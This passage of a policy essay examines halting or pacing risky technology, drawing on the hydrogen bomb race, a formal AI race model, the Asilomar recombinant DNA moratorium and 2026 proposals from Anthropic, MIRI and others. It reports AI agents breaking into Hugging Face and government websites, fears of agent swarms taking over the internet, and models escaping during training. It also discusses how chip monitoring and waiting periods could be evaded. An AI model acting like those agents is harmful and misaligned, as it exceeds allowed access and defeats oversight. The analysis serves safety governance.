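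The Soviet government moved quickly after Truman's directive, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996). A government committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered scientists to build a one-megaton bomb (equal to a million tons of TNT) by 1954. That July the scientists considered settling for a very large atomic bomb, but decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, whose power was potentially almost unlimited.

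| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, at 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb, at 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A partly thermonuclear bomb, at 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo, at 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, at over a megaton |

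The bomb of August 1953 was about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and Edward Teller and other supporters of the American programme felt vindicated, as Physics Today recounts. But its design could not be scaled up as Mike's could. Soviet physicists discovered how to make a scalable bomb only in March and April 1954, after news of Castle Bravo had convinced them that an effective method existed. They had already ruled out most of the alternatives.

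### Was a chance missed?

The majority's hope that Stalin would follow an American example was almost certainly mistaken. Soviet theorists had worked on the problem for years, and the decision of July 1950 suggests that matching the Americans was not the only Soviet reason for wanting the hydrogen bomb. Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for expecting Soviet restraint.

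American restraint might still have been fairly safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York asks what would have happened if the United States had held back until the Soviet test of August 1953. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it did, and the Americans would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. A lead of a few months for either country would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons usually takes years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had its atomic arsenal, including bombs like King.

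York thought it more likely that, without the example of Mike, the Soviet test would have come in 1957 or 1958. Goncharov's later account supports him on this point, since an American test spurred Soviet physicists to find the method. York put the chance of avoiding the hydrogen bomb altogether at well below 50 percent, but thought the attempt worth a small risk. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but rejects his political one. He argues that no president could have renounced the bomb unilaterally and then survived politically after news of an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

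A ban on tests would have avoided that difficulty, because it would have bound both sides. It would have let theoretical research continue and required no inspectors on Soviet soil. The Americans had detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside the country, and could have watched for a hydrogen bomb in the same way. The ban would have needed to define carefully what it prohibited. The General Advisory Committee itself supported "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to improve an ordinary explosion, and the Soviet bomb of 1953 fell somewhere between a boosted bomb and a true hydrogen bomb. A limit on the size of explosions might have been easier to check than a ban on fusion.

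Stalin had rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and would probably have rejected this too. But he died in March 1953, four months after Mike. York thinks Eisenhower, who had become president that January, and Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin's death, took arms control more seriously than their predecessors had. In hindsight, a few months' delay in 1952 would have done the Americans little harm, though nobody in Washington could have known how far behind the Soviet Union was.

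So Truman's government probably missed a chance, but a small one. The stronger criticism is that nobody worked out how to ask, even though asking would have had little downside.

A ban on the weapon was practical for two reasons. A country that broke the ban would have had to set off an enormous explosion before it could rely on its bomb, and the other side would then have had years to respond. Neither reason applies to advanced AI, because a company can test a model in secret inside a data centre and, once the model is trained, start thousands of copies the same day.

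### How a race reduces safety

Truman's fear of falling behind has a mathematical counterpart. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

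A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or complete safety if μ/(ne) is above 1. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by choosing a lower safety level.

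Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. To discourage it, the leader has to keep its safety no higher than Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.5 can be completely safe, but one with a gap of 0.1 runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

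The table shows the average risk when μ is 1 and e is 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

When there are only two teams, knowing where they stand relative to each other does the most harm, because a team that is slightly behind can tell exactly how little safety it needs to give up to get ahead. Without that knowledge, cutting corners would probably be a waste, since the team might have won anyway or lost regardless.

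The teams in the model can't stop or make agreements, so it can't show that a halt would fail. It does suggest that openness can do harm. An inspector who reports that a company is obeying the rules makes it easier for others to obey them, but reporting that the company is two months behind the leader may make the race worse. A single public score for every AI model, such as OpenAI's perplexity measure, could also make the race worse, though rivals can already learn a lot by testing each other's products.

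### Pressure on the AI companies

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The race model predicts that a company with a narrow lead will behave this way. Fermi and Rabi, by contrast, would have refrained if their rivals did too, and two sides with that policy can both stop. But if two companies will each pause only when well ahead of the other, at most one can pause, and neither will when they are level.

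Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer to the Fermi-Rabi position in January 2026. Lord Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go ahead without him.

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the companies. Employees wrote a letter in July, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that even its own developers think superintelligence might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

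A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

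Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that even one or two extra years, spent on making AI behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
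2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. This step is useful because companies can't rely on each other's promises until somebody can check them, but it doesn't require anybody to slow down. The second step may need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law. Amodei also says that pacing does not mean halting. He added further proposals in November.

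Critics who want a ban consider pacing inadequate. Andrea Miotti, who runs the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction. He is right that a fatal technology is still fatal if it arrives later, but Amodei expects the technology to become safer in the meantime. They disagree about whether one or two years of research would make enough difference.

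### Proposals for a binding halt

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing AI.

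The draft would bar developers from using more than 10²⁴ calculations in total to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier.

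Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't yet exist.

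Three professors at Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, describe a different plan, which they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, for instance by building a model's structure and learned settings into the chip. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

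The main attraction of the hardwired pause is that it would be slow to reverse. A government that had retired its training chips would have to make new ones before it could resume the race, which would give others time to notice. But if developers later found a dangerous flaw in a model built into a chip, they couldn't retrain it and would have to restrict or replace the chip. So far the plan is only a proposal by researchers, and no government has backed it.

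The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti calls it the first bill of its kind in the world. More than 70 members of Parliament from several parties soon urged the prime minister to adopt it. The bill was still before Parliament that month, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation with similar aims.

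The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. Such talks could eventually lead to limits, but a channel for reporting incidents doesn't stop anyone from building more powerful systems. On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

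### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the best thing to monitor. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German firm for mirrors. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Large data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and satellites can photograph them, as Miotti points out in Persuasion.

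Training a model well beyond those of 2026 would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the Berkeley professors. Anyone cheating would have to hide the chips or persuade inspectors that they were doing something else. The second might be possible, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, as the model attempts problems. Inspectors would need to know what happens to the results. The treaty would therefore keep inspectors on site until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report how a chip is being used.

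Small groups of chips are much harder to find. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the prohibited level. The 16-chip limit is useful because of this gap.

Algorithmic progress would weaken it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a cheat would need only a twenty-seventh of the calculations, and the 16 chips could finish the four-year task in less than two months. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would have to inspect many more ordinary computers.

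Satellites can't detect the discovery of a better algorithm, which a researcher can think of at home, test on a few chips and describe in a short message. The draft treaty's ban on dangerous research would probably stop companies from publishing such work or openly hiring people to do it, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might expose some secret projects. But nobody could rule out a secret discovery. The halt would therefore last only until training needed so little computing power that developers could hide it, and nobody can say when that will be. Miotti thinks it could happen within a few years, while the Berkeley professors' estimate of a decade or more also depends on how fast efficiency improves.

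Existing models are another gap, because inspectors can count chips but a government could keep a secret copy of a model. Restrictions on hardware would limit how many copies the government could run and how far it could improve them.

### Objections and replies

States may join a halt and cheat in secret. The Berkeley professors reply that governments would be in a repeated game, in which the gains from cheating once may be smaller than the losses if the agreement collapses. This argument works for most treaties, but less well for one on superintelligence. If a government believed the first superintelligence would give it lasting control over its rivals, it would not expect them to be able to punish it later. Early detection is therefore essential, because the threat of retaliation would deter such a government only if others could catch it before it succeeded.

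A halt might also favour authoritarian states, because democracies have journalists, courts and employees who can speak out, which makes cheating harder. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead and create some new risks of authoritarian power, though fewer than they expect from the race. They would let the United States and China each use its own intelligence agencies to verify the other's compliance. It also helps that most of the chip supply chain is in democratic countries. If America's lead is only about six months, giving it up would be a small concession for a halt that China also observes, but a bad exchange if China could cheat undetected.

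Dean Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, arguing that a real ban would need a global body with enormous power. Miotti answers that strong countries could ban superintelligence at home and use sanctions and export controls against anyone else who tried to build it, with no global regulator. The draft treaty would not restrict small training runs. These replies seem adequate for the first few years. But as training became more efficient, inspectors would need access to smaller and smaller computers, and a ban on research would from the first day restrict what scientists may investigate. An indefinite halt would therefore require more and more intrusive powers, which is a good reason to use the time it provides to make a halt unnecessary.

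Other countries also worry that the leading powers would never let them catch up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognised five nuclear-armed states and asked all others to forgo nuclear weapons. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and could decide whom to admit. The Berkeley professors concede that companies whose models had already won approval might also become privileged monopolists.

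Supporters can reply that other countries would do no better under the race, because its winner might gain a much more complete monopoly. During a halt, nobody would have superintelligence. Governments could regulate the prices of approved models and offer other countries access to them, and the council could grow. That answers the complaint about the halt itself, but not about how it ends. If two countries alone can decide when to lift the ban, they can do so when they are ready to move first. Other countries would have good reason to ask for a say in that decision before joining.

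## What a deliberate decision to proceed would require

A group that can hold back can also decide to go ahead later, with better information. Recombinant DNA research is the closest to a complete example. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments, and within two years they were working under written rules that allowed most of the research to continue.

### The recombinant DNA halt

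In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium he planned to use, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got out. At a summer school in Sicily that year, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people argued about the hazards until around midnight. Berg decided not to put the virus's genes into bacteria.

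Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made such work much easier by inserting genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside a bacterium. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalls in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to chair a committee, which met at MIT in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

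1. giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the genes for toxins;
2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

The committee wanted the halt to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and settled some of the open questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the committee as saying that a third type of experiment, inserting animal DNA in general, should "not be undertaken lightly". Cohen and Boyer both signed the call for a halt. The committee could not enforce it, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

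In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Three working groups had assessed the dangers of plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms, but they had very little data. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening a lawyer explained what an infected technician might win in court, which reportedly made a strong impression. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and in the morning only a handful of participants voted against it.

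The statement matched precautions to estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, and riskier ones needed better-sealed rooms, weakened bacteria or both. Participants thought some experiments, including copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, were too dangerous to do with the methods of the time. *Trust in Science* describes the outcome as a refinement and partial lifting of the original ban.

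In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed building of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels of biological containment for the bacteria, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. A scientist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey or human DNA needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so using a weaker bacterium could compensate for a less secure laboratory.

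NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic pathogen. In a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the rules or needed only modest precautions, and half a century of such research has caused no known epidemic.

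### Why the halt worked and what it left out

The halt was short and covered only two types of experiment, and biologists knew a meeting would review it within months. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and they depended on one another for materials. Some of those who stood to gain most from the research had asked for the halt, so it was hard to dismiss as an attack on science. Afterwards, NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding.

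It also helped that researchers could study the danger while accepting only some of it, since they could infect mice in a sealed laboratory without exposing a city. They were also working with *E. coli*, arguably the best-understood species in the world, "man included", according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*.

They were also lucky that the danger turned out to be small. A careless procedure would probably have ended just as well, so the good outcome is weak evidence that this one was careful. The mouse experiment is better evidence, because it could have come out the other way and given NIH a reason to keep its rules strict.

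*A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions people were asking at the time: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the methods would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The Asilomar organisers addressed only the first. They invited mostly molecular biologists, and nobody spoke for laboratory cleaners or people living near the laboratories, although *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that genetic engineering was already widely debated in public.

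In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents with no expertise in the field. After several months the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The consultation delayed the research by about half a year.

The more serious omission was biological weapons. The treaty banning them came into force a month after Asilomar, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was already building a secret programme that would use the new methods to make pathogens more dangerous. Weakened bacteria and sealed rooms protect people against accidents, but not against a government that wants the organism to spread.

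Compliance with the guidelines was also voluntary for private companies. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

### The elements of a decision

Asilomar and the less successful cases suggest nine things that a deliberate decision to cross a threshold needs.

The first requirement is a precise question. "Should we develop this technology?" is too vague, because learning about a technology, building it, testing it and deploying it can carry very different dangers. The question also has to include the alternatives. Truman's advisers asked whether to build the hydrogen bomb or renounce it alone, so nobody studied a mutual pledge not to build it. Somebody must also notice that there is a decision to make. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, suggests treating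 a decision as high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster.

The decision would also require standards of evidence set before the results are in. The reviewers of the Brookhaven collider first calculated the risk and then called it comfortable. Without a standard, people who have spent years on a project can always conclude that the evidence is good enough. The standard should also specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, which is the most likely result.

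Independent review can catch errors that the builders share, such as the one behind Castle Bravo's unexpected yield. Independence means someone other than the applicant chooses the reviewers, pays them and decides what they may see. A safety case gives the reviewers a specific argument to challenge.

A named body must have the authority to say yes or no. When the organisers of the 2015 genome-editing summit asked for broad societal consensus, they appointed nobody to judge whether it existed, and He Jiankui judged for himself. Governments can also exercise power without a settled procedure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Outsiders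 had little chance to learn what had changed or to object.

The body that decides whether to proceed needs a decision rule that covers what happens if its members can't agree. If the rule is unclear, supporters of a project can keep bringing it back until they get a favourable vote. If nobody has chosen a default, a deadlock usually favours whoever is already building.

Crossing in stages lets people find a mistake while it is still small. Suppose a project has four stages, with a review before each, and every review independently catches half of the dangerous technologies that reach it. Only one dangerous technology in sixteen reaches the final stage. But if the second stage is irreversible, only two reviews come before it, so one in four gets that far, and the last two reviews can only catch the danger after it is too late to turn back.

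Proceeding in stages is of little use without the power to stop. That power requires legal authority, a practical way to shut the work down, and someone watching closely enough to know when to use it. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be for a long-running geoengineering programme.

Compensation for people who are harmed has to be arranged before the harm, while the developer still has money and a reason to agree. Without it, the developer keeps the gains while strangers bear part of the losses, which makes crossing the threshold look better to the developer than it is. Since 1957 the United States has required operators of nuclear power stations to insure against accidents, though it also caps what they must pay. Requiring compensation can discourage smaller disasters but does little about extinction.

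Finally, the decision needs a public record of the evidence, the reasons and any dissent, so that people can check it later. Historians still can't establish, for example, whether Compton ever set a limit for the Trinity test. Some details, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, should stay secret, but the body can disclose that it withheld them and let cleared reviewers check them.

A procedure with all nine elements can still lack legitimacy if the people exposed to the danger had no say in it. It can also reach the wrong answer, and the elements mainly give people several chances to notice the mistake.

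### A choice for humanity

In an interview with the *Guardian* in December 2025, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that humanity would have to choose, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called doing so "the ultimate risk" and said it might bring enormous benefits or be the moment when people lose control.

Kaplan posed a question but did not say who should answer it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that six months later Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. The company's chief executive gave a fuller answer in a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026.

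Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so they should ask how to build it as well as whether to. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes five principles for American law, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

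1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before releasing it. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
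3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of a model that exceeded one without matching safety and security.

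The most important change is that the rules would apply before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in 2026 belonged to models still in development or testing. A law that applied only to products would have come too late. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed only a power to block the deployment of dangerous models. The November essay extends that power to training.

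| Element | Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Which experiments are safe enough, and with what containment? | May this company train, use or release this model? |
| Evidence standards fixed beforehand | Yes, but based mostly on guesses | Left to an agency |
| Independent review | Weak, since most judges worked in the field | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
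| Body with authority | NIH, over the research it funded | A federal agency, over frontier companies |
| Decision rule | A vote at Asilomar, then NIH's judgement | "Unacceptable risk", under a defined administrative process |
| Crossing in stages | Containment levels, relaxed as evidence came in | Checks before training, internal use and release, plus a wait |
| Power to stop | Withdrawal of funding | Legal power to block |
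| Provision for those harmed | Ordinary lawsuits | Ordinary lawsuits, even against companies that obeyed the rules |
| Public record | Journalists at the meeting, published guidelines | Serious incidents disclosed, sensitive details kept for evaluators and regulators |

On paper, Amodei's plan is stronger on authority, independence and the power to stop. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as wanting a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that he would leave existing liability in place, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the damage.

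The plan is weakest on what evidence would justify proceeding. Biologists in 1976 could look up their experiment in a table to see what kind of laboratory it required. Nobody has written such a table for AI, and Amodei leaves that task to an agency. A measure such as perplexity could indicate when to examine a model, but not what results would count as safe.

The plan also doesn't require anyone to answer Kaplan's question. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement or understanding, and he wants the waiting period to help set a limit. But the agency would judge one model at a time. Each model might pass while doing a little more of the work of building the next, until people had handed over AI research without ever deciding to. A law could prevent this by requiring separate approval for full recursive self-improvement.

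### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

Anthropic has started a shorter version of the wait on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately.

The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while it worked on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Smaller-scale research continued. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, that it had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues, and that the company would extend it if the safeguards were still inadequate in January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,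 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, and they make it easier to believe that Anthropic would accept a law. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic can change them at any time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

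### Are the waits long enough?

Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that AI escapes human control six generations after it begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days at each generation would postpone the disaster by 84 days. The waits required by the proposed law would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, but Anthropic will not wait that long unless its rivals must do the same. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally delay doing so.

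His arithmetic is right, but a wait also limits how much AI development can accelerate. In the earlier example of self-improvement, each generation takes 30 per cent less time than the one before. A 14-day wait adds only 4 per cent to the twelve months the first generation takes. The tenth takes about 15 days to develop, so a 14-day wait nearly doubles the time and a 90-day wait makes it seven times as long. However fast development becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four.

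The critics are right about Anthropic's trial, because twenty-six generations a year would still be far too many for people to study. Four generations a year might be manageable if three months were enough to find a new model's dangerous abilities, but nobody knows whether it is. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even the longer waits would let companies get "dangerously close to the line", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

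A company could also get around a waiting period by using its previous model to do the research in the meantime, or by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

A longer wait doesn't help if the irreversible step comes before it. The 60 to 90 days begin once the model exists. By then it may have escaped during training, or somebody may have stolen a copy, and the inspectors couldn't reverse either. Only the assessment before training comes early enough, but at that point researchers can test only earlier models. The NIH scientists were in a much better position because they could put one virus into one strain of bacteria inside a sealed building. The nearest equivalent for AI is to train the model on isolated computers under strict security, and to require the strongest evidence before training starts.

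### Who watches the regulator?

Critics from opposite sides say Amodei's plan invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, says the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue instead that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports.

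Sacks's objection depends on where the law sets the threshold. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, includes the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1 per cent of what the largest models use. That threshold could cover many smaller companies. But a much higher one could miss dangerous models, since Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting small companies whose models show no dangerous abilities in a basic test.

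Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer. If the tests are poor, a regulator's approval may make people less careful than they would be without it. Mowshowitz worries that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He also says evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their secrets. A regulator could refuse approval whenever the evidence is inconclusive, but that would bring the plan much closer to the pause that Amodei rejects.

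Hot Air also claims that the outside auditors are independent of Anthropic only in name. Few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them share friends, employers and donors, though the article relies heavily on insinuation about people's private lives. Amodei himself compares outside evaluation to bank supervision, where the government employs the supervisors, but he would also allow private evaluators. These evaluators would have less to gain from going easy on the companies if the government hired them, assigned them to companies and barred them from joining those companies for some years afterwards.

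Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it, which seems the fairest test. Ya Libnan observes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

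### The long reflection

Every procedure so far assesses whether a technology is safe enough. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should also work out what it wants before doing anything it can't undo.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides the future into three steps. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then begin the long reflection, a period of perhaps many generations in which people think and argue about what kind of future would be best. It would commit itself to one only after that. In Ord's account, ordinary life, science and politics would go on during the reflection, and people would put off only the steps that later generations could not reverse.

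The argument for delay is that humanity has made serious moral mistakes before, such as accepting slavery, and is probably wrong about something now. If it spread today's values across the galaxy, or built them into machines that outlast everyone, it could make its mistakes permanent. A delay of a few centuries would be very short compared with the future it would protect.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that a long reflection will ever happen but treats it as an ideal to approach. He wants a world with many different societies, free debate and no one group in control, so that better ideas have a chance to win.

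The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2021 that someone would have to stop every country, company and wealthy person from doing anything irreversible for centuries. That would take something like a world government, whose leaders would have good reasons to declare the reflection unfinished. MacAskill sees a similar difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox. People may first have to make some institutions permanent to prevent anyone from locking in humanity's values.

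A long wait would also be hard on people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, as in Bostrom's timing model, more than 90 per cent will die within a century. A long reflection need not delay ordinary medicine, but it might delay the superintelligence that Bostrom hopes would cure ageing. Even centuries of debate might leave people divided, or lead them to adopt whatever views the most powerful groups preferred. Cremer and Kemp already make a similar criticism of the field.

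For AI, the greatest difficulty is the order of the steps. Ord puts safety first and reflection second, so the long reflection can't guide the dangerous choices humanity has to make on the way to safety. Kaplan estimates that one of those choices is at most a few years away. A halt based on controlling computer chips might last a decade or so, which is enough time to hold assemblies, test models and write a law, but not to settle what the best future would be. In that time people could still follow the rule behind Ord's proposal and leave any step they can't reverse until last.
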